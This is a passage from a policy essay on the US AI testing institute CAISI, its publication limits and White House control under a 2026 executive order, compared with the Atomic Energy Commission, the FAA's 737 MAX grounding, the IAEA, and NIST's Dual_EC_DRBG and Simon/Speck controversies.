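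The most likely explanation is that publication now depends on permission, and that reports on Chinese models get it more easily. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for those reports, and they have support in Congress. On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepts a large role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing and praises CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for warning businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws. Three weeks later the institute published such a comparison, though there is no evidence that the letter was the cause.

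The sensitivity of test results alone doesn't explain what the institute can publish. CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 includes scores for three American models on nine benchmarks, two of which test hacking. CAISI ran those tests with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, to measure everything the models could do. Officials were evidently willing to publish an American model's hacking scores for comparison with a Chinese model's.

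### White House direction

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the institute six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions.

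All of this comes from unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department. Four weeks later, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The plan may have changed, or the sources may have described the same arrangement differently. Both sets of sources say that instructions now come from the White House.

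If the plan went ahead, the institute's senior officials would take their findings to one of the men who had reportedly stopped the institute from publishing. Its superiors can withhold what it finds, so it lacks the independence it would need to call a pause, even though the Associated Press described it as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department.

In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, above the whole effort as his "AI czar". Reuters described the assignment as coordinating the government's work to maintain American leadership in AI. Competitiveness is therefore both one of the institute's own tasks and the assignment of the official above it.

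The officials above the institute are divided. In June, sources told Axios that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. According to the Journal's sources, some officials also believed that the new order had given another group work that CAISI was already doing. A warning could be delayed between offices like these even if nobody meant to suppress it, and outsiders couldn't tell that delay from a deliberate one.

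### Executive Order 14409

The order that prompted the halt, signed on June 2, created a second route for judging American models. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the lead on this route to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, among others.

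These agencies had 60 days to build classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting listed officials, none of whom is from Commerce or NIST. The institute can offer its view while others design the benchmarks, but it has no guaranteed role in applying them.

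The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate. The order's sentence is ambiguous and may refer only to the threshold, but the order doesn't require anyone to tell the public under either reading.

Section 3 also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was still building counted as covered. If it did, the developer could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, and could help choose those partners. The section contains no instruction to stop training or to hold back a model that does badly.

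The benchmarks also cover only hacking, so the model in the nerve agent case could fail every chemical weapons test the institute has and still fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking.

The last clause of section 3 prevents the section from being read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It doesn't ban licensing, however, and another part of the order preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. That left room for Lutnick to demand a license from Anthropic under export law ten days later. Companies reading the order in early June could reasonably have expected a voluntary process, but by July they would have known that a mandatory one existed alongside it.

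The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, concluded in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it would risk retaliation. The Center also doubted that the agencies could do the work, because the cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI.

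The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency about testing. The practice of keeping results from the public therefore predates the June order, which adds classification.

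### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at about the deadline. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would attend a meeting about it the next day, but wouldn't say what was in it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Four days later, many of the details were still confidential, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. As of September 10, the White House still had not published the framework, according to CBS News.

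A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined, in a letter from Cairncross's office, to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Little else about the framework is public. Reuters reported that the institute has a role in it but did not say what the role is. The companies at the August meeting presumably know more about the rules than anyone else outside the government, so the developers under review can see at least some of a standard that is hidden from foreign competitors and the public.

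### What secrecy does to neutrality

Outsiders can't check whether officials apply one standard to everyone unless they know what it is. In the joint tests in July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. If the government used that test, a threshold of 15 steps would catch models from both countries, 20 would catch only the American ones, and 30 would catch neither. Each could be defensible, but an outsider who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether officials chose it because of the danger or because of the companies it would affect.

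Secrecy also hides evidence in the institute's favor. American models are better at hacking, so a single threshold applied honestly would restrain American companies first. A foreign developer who could see that happen would have good reason to trust the institute's next decision.

It is even harder to detect whether the institute calls pauses selectively. If it called a pause on one company, a competitor abroad would want to know whether the institute had found the same danger in other companies' models and done nothing. Outsiders could not tell, because a release that follows a suppressed warning looks the same to the public as one that follows a clean test.

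Even the absence of a list of tested models matters. In the earlier worked example, a neutral institute's silence lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 10% to 2.3%, on the assumption that it had tested every model. Suppose instead that companies submit half their models, picked without regard to danger, and that nobody outside knows which half. Out of 2,000 models, 200 are dangerous. The institute never sees 100 of these and misses 20 of the rest. Of the 1,800 safe models, it stays silent about 1,755. The chance of danger after silence is then:

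120 ÷ (120 + 1,755) = 6.4%

That 10% is about the same as after silence from the reluctant institute, although this institute has no bias. If it published the names of the models it had tested, the figure would return to 2.3% for those models and stay at 10% for the others. Customers could then treat tested and untested models differently, and the list would be of little use to an attacker.

It is also hard to tell a security judgment from an industrial one. The June order's stated purpose is to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance", so a decision made under it could serve either aim. The length of the review is an example of the two mixing. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day window because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation, and press reports suggested that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March,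 dropped his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days. Thirty days may be enough to test a model's hacking abilities, but the choice seems to have depended more on what industry's allies would accept than on how long the tests take. The public knows this only because people talked to reporters.

### The case for secrecy and for closeness to the president

Some secrecy is necessary. Publishing details of how a model breaks into a hospital's network would help people who want to do the same. According to the Journal, the June instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An institute that published everything would also soon lose its access to classified information about threats.

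But this justifies hiding only the dangerous details, which the institute has done before. In the GLM-5.2 report, it described each private test in a few sentences and gave the scores without the questions. For biology, it reported how often each model answered sensitive requests, but not the requests or the answers. It could do much the same for a classified benchmark by publishing the threshold, the models tested and whether each one passed. Even that could occasionally help an enemy, for instance by revealing that a model already on sale had failed and had no fix yet. Delaying publication would deal with most such cases.

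Critics underrate the argument for moving the institute closer to the White House. Supporters argue, according to the Associated Press, that the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. It had little of either at the Commerce Department, with only about $15 million for 2026 even after a loan from a government technology fund. Transformer, which reported that figure, called the institute's technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, some of the strongest in Washington. But it found that nobody in the government or at the companies had to listen to them. When Lutnick's department restricted Anthropic's models in June, its own testers reportedly had only a marginal role. Staff who brief the president's advisers directly may have a better chance of stopping a dangerous release than staff whose reports go through two layers of another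 department.

An AI institute can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute publishes evaluations that name American models. If the US institute's officials move to the White House and it begins publishing its reports on American models, the move will have helped. So far, any gain in influence is only a hope, and the people who would receive the findings include an official who reportedly ordered the institute to stop publishing them.

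## Agencies that had to promote and restrain the same industry

Officials who wanted an industry to grow have kept warnings about it quiet before. The US government once made one agency responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and gave another agency similar duties for aviation. Congress later tried to separate the duties in both cases.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote and regulate a new private nuclear industry. These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers raised doubts about Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that utilities wanted to build near Detroit. The AEC withheld the advisers' report from its congressional oversight committee and from the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that favors advanced reactors. The AEC's chairman,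 Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the license application was still under review, and the commission eventually granted a conditional permit. Ten years later some of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water drains away, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In late 1970, AEC researchers in Idaho tested such a system on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

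The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, so the tests didn't prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress, according to the official history of regulation published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor. The results came at an awkward time, when utilities wanted faster licensing and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. The AEC had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder development, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. The theory of agencies with several goals would predict that shift.

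The AEC acted on the results in June 1971, when it issued interim rules that limited how much heat reactors could generate, which would force some plants to run below full power. Its duty to promote the industry therefore didn't stop the AEC from imposing limits, but it did lead the agency to impose them in a hurry and with as little debate as possible. When news of the tests got out, critics demanded a halt to licensing and the shutdown of all 11 plants then operating. The AEC had to hold 135 days of public hearings, at which its own experts disagreed with one another. The final rule differed from the interim rules in only a few respects, though important ones. The AEC's technical judgment thus held up fairly well, and its secrecy caused much of the damage to its credibility.

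Nuclear plants release more waste heat into rivers than coal plants do, and in the late 1960s members of Congress proposed letting the AEC regulate that heat. The agency feared this would put nuclear power at a disadvantage, so it opposed the bills unless fossil fuel plants had to meet the same conditions. Equal treatment is a fair principle, but an agency concerned only with safety would have had little reason to refuse the power to protect rivers just because coal plants might benefit.

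By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) duties to promote and regulate the industry, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that could license plants faster. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on October 11, 1974, and that its two successor agencies opened the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the other agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over development.

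### Whether the split changed anything

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and about half of a reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. According to its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety primary consideration. One NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC had considered requiring extra instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but opposition from an industry association delayed them.

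Warnings also got stuck inside the new agency. In 1977, operators at a plant in Ohio cut off emergency cooling water during an incident. An NRC inspector raised the problem the next year and got no response for about five months. He then took it directly to two commissioners, one week before operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake. The NRC had no reliable way to get a finding from an inspector to someone who could act on it, so his warning could stall without anyone suppressing it to promote nuclear power.

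The Kemeny Commission was judging an agency that was only four years old and had inherited its regulatory work from the AEC, so the old habits it found are unsurprising. The split did make a lasting difference by giving regulators the final say on safety, so that they no longer answered to people who were also developing reactors.

After the accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licenses to new plants. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, issued its first full-power license that August, and approved more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years. The halt was much closer to calling a pause than anything the AEC had done, because it affected every plant waiting for a license. But the NRC acted only after a partial meltdown, and after an accident like that even the AEC might have done the same. The case shows that a separate regulator can pause an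 industry and later let it resume, but not that separation makes an early pause likely.

Separation can also weaken over time. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that a 2024 law and an executive order by President Trump have made the NRC more efficient. But they warn that further changes could undermine its independence and public confidence. A future administration could put similar pressure on a separate AI regulator without formally giving it a competitiveness mandate.

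### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in 1958 with a duty to both regulate and promote aviation. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades in May 1996, critics suggested that the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, according to Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to make safety the agency's only primary mission. That October, Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which has a section called "Elimination of dual mandate".

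The section changed less than its title suggests. During the debate, a senator said in the Congressional Record that the bill would settle the question of the FAA's mission "once and for all". But the negotiators who wrote the final text said in a joint statement published by the U.S. Congress that they did not mean to change the FAA's organization or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. They removed promotional language from one part of the law and made safety the highest priority, but they kept an instruction to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The 1996 change therefore shows whether demoting an agency's promotional duty is enough, but it is a poor test of what happens when an agency loses that duty completely.

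### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An FAA analysis, which a House committee disclosed in 2019, estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

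| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |

The United States, which builds the aircraft, was the last of the four to ground it and the first to clear it to fly again. The early clearance is less suspicious than it looks, because the FAA certifies Boeing's designs and other regulators would normally wait for it to approve the changes, but the late grounding needs more explanation.

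Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX 8 on the same day as China, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). China's decision could still be attributed to politics at that point, as FlightGlobal observed. That became harder on March 12, when Britain and then the European Union halted flights. The FAA still saw "no basis" for grounding the aircraft that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019). By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, more than 40 countries had banned it, Skift (2019) reported.

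Canada grounded the 737 MAX on the morning of March 13, citing satellite data, and the FAA followed that afternoon. The FAA's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the data showed a flight path "very close" to that of the Lion Air aircraft.

This supports the FAA's claim that it was waiting for evidence, since Canada relied on the same kind of data only hours earlier. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reviewed FAA emails and found that they also supported the agency's explanation. Staff had struggled to interpret the first flight data, and some information suggested that MCAS might not have caused the second crash, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

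But engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the crashes looked alike, and officials chose to wait, Wallace reported for CNN. One engineer's unfinished analysis suggested a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days, according to West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). If that figure was right, and before allowing for the aircraft other countries had already grounded, waiting three days carried a risk of 1 − 0.75^(3/60), or about 1.4%, which is enormous for an airliner.

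The FAA differed from most other regulators in where it placed the burden of proof. China and Europe grounded the MAX because nobody could show that it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause. A preference for an industry can affect an agency in this way without anyone lying or taking orders. The FAA's officials may have believed they were being rigorous. They might also have demanded less evidence before grounding a foreign aircraft, but the MAX case alone can't show whether they would have.

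The final decision to ground the MAX also went against Boeing's interests less than it appeared to. Aviation Today (2019) reported that President Trump announced it himself and said that Boeing's chief executive agreed. Boeing published its own recommendation to suspend flights nine minutes before the FAA's statement, according to times listed by Flightradar24 (2019). By then most of the world had closed its airspace to the MAX, so continued US flights would have saved Boeing little and might have further damaged trust in the company.

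### Europe and China check for themselves

Foreign regulators had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft. For the MAX, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency insisted on its own review and test flights. It cleared the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA and required the same design changes, but differed on a few operating rules, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning. The European review largely confirmed the FAA's work, but Europe had good reason to check. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the process meant to restore confidence in the aircraft, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

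China cleared the 737 MAX to fly ten months after Europe did, and its airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China's regulator had asked for proven design changes, retrained pilots and clear findings from the crash investigations. These conditions were reasonable, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a competing airliner, the C919, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the delay was due to caution.

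Europe also had a stake, because it is home to Airbus. By the reasoning about biased advisers, the Chinese and European groundings deserved less weight than an American one. But Indonesia and Ethiopia, which build no competing jets, grounded the MAX too. Commercial rivalry was a poor explanation for agreement among regulators with such different interests.

The 1996 amendment couldn't have removed the country's interest in Boeing's success, which came from jobs, exports and political influence. It also didn't make the FAA less dependent on the company. The FAA lets Boeing employees do some of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found weaknesses in this arrangement that had hindered oversight of the 737 MAX. The US AI institute depends on developers for access to their models, and would still do so if Congress removed its competitiveness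 mandate.

The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. It grounded similar aircraft "within hours", its administrator said in a statement quoted by One Mile at a Time. The cases aren't quite comparable, because a hole in the fuselage is easier to interpret than a flight path. Still, Boeing was no less important to the economy than it had been in 2019. The most likely reason for the change is that officials had seen how hesitating in 2019 hurt the agency.

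### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to both promote nuclear technology and inspect its use since 1957. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that countries don't use its help for military purposes. Its staff help countries use nuclear technology in power, medicine and farming, and its inspectors check that nuclear material has not gone missing from peaceful programs.

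Governments still rely heavily on those inspectors, partly because these duties conflict less than they seem to. Finding that a country has diverted uranium doesn't close anyone's power plants. The nuclear trade depends on confidence that reactors abroad won't lead to bombs, so catching a violator can help the industry. A call to pause AI, by contrast, would stop the products that the US institute is supposed to promote.

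The IAEA also has no national industry to defend. Its board has thirty-five member countries, including rival exporters of reactors. Its inspectors measure physical material against fixed amounts, such as the eight kilograms of plutonium that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Most countries also have little choice about inspections, because those that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept them. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they trust the inspectors.

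The IAEA has made serious mistakes, such as missing Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before 1991, largely because its inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared. There is little sign that the agency's role in promoting nuclear energy contributed. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived program in Iraq. He was right, but the United States invaded that month anyway. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, accusing it of bias. An international body can therefore be right about the facts and still fail to persuade a government that has a strong reason to reject them.

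Promoting an industry worldwide differs from promoting one country's industry. An agency that wants nuclear power to succeed in every country has no commercial reason to excuse a French reactor and condemn a Russian one. But it would have a reason to resist a worldwide halt to reactor building, which would harm the whole industry. A global mandate removes a motive to call pauses selectively but leaves the motive to call too few. An AI body modeled on the IAEA might therefore satisfy a Chinese developer worried about American favoritism and still disappoint a citizen worried about AI companies in general.

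### Carrigan's evidence on competing mandates

Famous failures are a biased sample, because commissions don't investigate agencies that balance their duties well. Carrigan tried to correct for this in the 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, which expanded his 2012 dissertation. He combined a statistical comparison of agencies, a case study and a formal model. His starting point was the belief, common after the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, that regulators fail because they have jobs besides regulating.

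The statistical part of *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* covered about 1,000 federal programs rated between 2002 and 2008, with half of each rating based on results. Regulators with other major functions scored lower. Agencies with more programs also performed worse, which is a bad sign for a small institute with a long list of assignments.

The ratings don't measure whether an agency stopped something dangerous in time. Congress also doesn't assign duties at random. It may give several to agencies whose work is already difficult, and that difficulty would then explain some of the poor performance.

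Carrigan's case study was the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated their safety until the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Many people concluded that the pursuit of revenue had corrupted the agency's safety work, and the Obama administration broke it up. Carrigan disputed this explanation because the royalty collectors worked largely apart from the safety regulators, and the agency's emphasis on oil production matched what elected politicians had wanted for years. If he is right, a separate safety agency under the same politicians might have made many of the same choices.

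Separation also has drawbacks. Before Congress reformed bank regulation in 2010, defenders of the Federal Reserve argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed for setting interest rates and deciding which banks to rescue, as Carrigan describes. Opponents replied that several large banks had failed under its supervision. In AI, the people who write measurement standards learn from testing models, and developers may share more with an office that also helps them. If Congress moved testing to a new agency, its testers would have a clearer purpose but might have less access and expertise at first. Disputes over safety and competitiveness would continue between the two agencies, and the White House would settle them.

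Separating promotion from restraint can still be worthwhile in some cases. A dispute between two agencies is more likely to leave a record that Congress or a journalist can find than a dispute within one agency, which its head can settle privately. For a pause call, this may matter more than efficiency, because the audience needs to know whether anyone overruled the testers.

### Why AI is a harder case

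Aviation regulators had a great deal of evidence in March 2019, including two wrecks and satellite tracks of both flights, and they still disagreed for three days. An AI institute would usually have to call a pause before anyone had died. In the nerve agent case, its evidence would be a trial with volunteers, and a developer could dispute whether real poisoners would do as well as the volunteers.

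Nuclear regulators also had to judge disasters that had not yet happened. In 1975 the NRC published a study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, that estimated the chance of a severe accident by tracing how smaller failures could combine. Critics objected that it overlooked many ways an accident could happen. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. AI evaluators are in a worse position than Rasmussen was, because they have no agreed failure rates for the parts. Developers and governments have no shared count of how often safeguards fail in use, and they don't agree on what counts as a failure. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what a single jailbreak had unlocked.

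A grounding is also easier to verify than a pause in AI training. Anyone with a flight-tracking website could check that the Boeing 737 MAX had stopped flying, and every country could close its own airspace without asking the FAA. A government can ban a foreign AI model from its market, but it can't easily see whether a company abroad is still training the next one.

A grounded aircraft manufacturer can also recover more easily than a paused AI developer. Boeing lost billions of dollars, but Airbus couldn't take over the market because it already had years of orders to fill. An AI developer that pauses may fear that a rival will use the time to build systems that speed up its research, after which catching up could be impossible. Officials who want their country to lead would share that fear, so the US institute could face more pressure than the FAA did over Boeing.

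The regulators who grounded the MAX early also had the advantage of learning they were right. Investigators concluded that MCAS had contributed to both crashes, and within two years even the FAA required Boeing to redesign it. If an AI pause prevented an attack, there would be no attack to investigate, and the companies that had lost money could keep saying the danger was never real.

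## Whether foreign developers would believe a call

If the institute called for a worldwide pause, the managers of a foreign company such as DeepSeek would lose money by obeying it, and they have no vote or representative in Washington. They would want answers to four questions before they stopped:

1. Is the danger real?
2. Have the American companies stopped too, including on work for their own government?
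3. Will the pause end when Washington finds that convenient?
4. Does stopping now cost more than waiting to see what everyone else does?

The institute's tests can settle only whether the danger is real. The answers to the other questions depend mostly on what American companies and the White House do after the institute calls a pause.

The closest evidence on how foreigners would react comes from cryptography. NIST, the institute's parent agency, has long published encryption standards used in other countries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, helped write some of them.

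### A random number standard with a possible backdoor

Encryption relies on secret keys, which computers make from random numbers. In the 2000s, NSA experts invented Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing such numbers. NIST adopted it, and so did the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has delegations from 162 countries.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding points together. Adding P to itself s times gives another point, sP. This is easy to compute, but working backward from sP to s is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps, where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

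output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next s = x(sP)

Some number d always exists for which P = dQ. Nobody can find it from the points alone, but someone who built one point from the other would know it. That person could take a single output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying by d then gives:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. With that number, the eavesdropper could predict all the generator's later output, including any keys made from it.

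Mathematicians in private industry showed in 2007 that Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor of this kind, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters report from 2017. NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years. Then Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in which the agency sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and counted ISO's approval of the method as a success. Reuters also found that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include the method in a software kit. The NSA declined to discuss it. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency knew d, but there were good reasons to suspect it did.

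NIST advised against using the method in September 2013 and removed it from its draft guidance the following April. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" as reasons. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) counted credibility and neutrality among NIST's main assets and reported that the affair had also cast doubt on its image as an independent scientific agency.

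NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the board recruited seven experts, including the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel. They found procedural weaknesses that had let the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm into the standard despite known concerns about its security. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the board praised NIST for its openness during the review but told it to hire more cryptographers. The board wrote that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". NIST's acting director agreed. In 2015, NIST published the final standard without the algorithm and described changes to its procedures and investments in a separate report (NIST, 2015).

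NIST already had a commercial mission at the time. When it announced the review, NIST (2014) said it promotes "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" and noted that the international community had widely adopted its security standards. Foreign users had evidently accepted standards from a body that openly promoted American industry. They lost confidence when they learned that a spy agency might have used NIST for its own purposes.

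A foreign developer might therefore worry less about the AI institute's competitiveness mandate than about its ties to the NSA, whose director now decides which American models need the closest review. But the comparison with encryption standards is limited, because a commercial bias in a pause call would directly harm foreign developers, while one in an encryption standard does little harm to a bank in Frankfurt that uses it.

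### Allies against two American ciphers

The NSA's next proposals met much more resistance. In 2013 it published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power, and the following year the American delegation proposed them to ISO. Experts from Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. "I don't trust the designers," Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters. A German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, asked how companies could be expected to use algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard just a few years before.

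The opponents also had technical objections. The NSA had not published a peer-reviewed analysis, academics had made some progress in attacking the ciphers, and it was unclear why anyone needed them. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's own defensive division, told Reuters there were "probably some legitimate questions" about the need for them.

For more than three years the NSA did not explain how it had designed the ciphers. At a meeting in the spring of 2017 it handed out a 22-page explanation and agreed to drop the weakest versions, but this barely changed the vote. In the ballot before the meeting, 15 countries had voted for the ciphers and 8 against, one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. The next ballot was 15 to 7, just enough to proceed, and the one after that was 14 to 8.

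Delegates had also asked whether the NSA knew of any attacks that outside researchers had not found, and its representatives refused to answer. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group said it lacked the confidence in the ciphers that a standard requires, but stressed that it was not passing judgment on their security.

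The ciphers may well have been sound. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported them, pointed out that nobody had broken them, but he also said that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". Not all of ISO rejected the ciphers, and in November 2018 it published two standards that use Simon and Speck in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

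The delegates had little to lose by refusing Simon and Speck, since similar ciphers already existed. A developer would have more reason to listen to a pause call, because ignoring an honest one could help cause a disaster. But it would have less evidence for judging the call, because an engineer in Beijing can't test an unreleased American model the way any cryptographer with a computer could try to break the ciphers. Experts who could examine the ciphers still suspected their makers of hiding something, so foreign developers who can't examine the model will be even more suspicious.

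### A suspicion that outlived its grounds

The NSA also supplied numbers for a much more important NIST standard, and for more than 25 years some people suspected a trick there too, almost certainly wrongly.

In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software comes from its stated source. The NSA had generated each curve by putting a number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. This should have prevented anyone from designing a curve with a hidden flaw. But the agency never explained where the seeds came from, so it could in theory have tried an enormous number of them until one produced a curve that only it knew how to break.

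Jerry Solinas, a former NSA employee, recalled making the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves from a joke phrase, and people searched for that phrase for years. In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used its Claude model to trace the seeds instead to an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed the result by rewriting the procedure and running it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

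The finding matters because it limits how much the NSA could have cheated. The two years in which it made the seeds, 1997 and 1998, contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda generously allowed for 16 usable curves from each starting time:

2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰

That is about a billion choices. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness that needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, a trillion times as many. It remains unexplained why the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, but the allowance of 16 curves more than covers this gap.

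Specialists had mostly stopped worrying well before 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* noted that most researchers already trusted the curves. According to Valsorda, the theories appealed mainly to non-specialists but still harmed confidence in good cryptography. He now recommends the NIST curves over a popular rival design, though the industry is preparing to replace both with methods that can withstand quantum computers.

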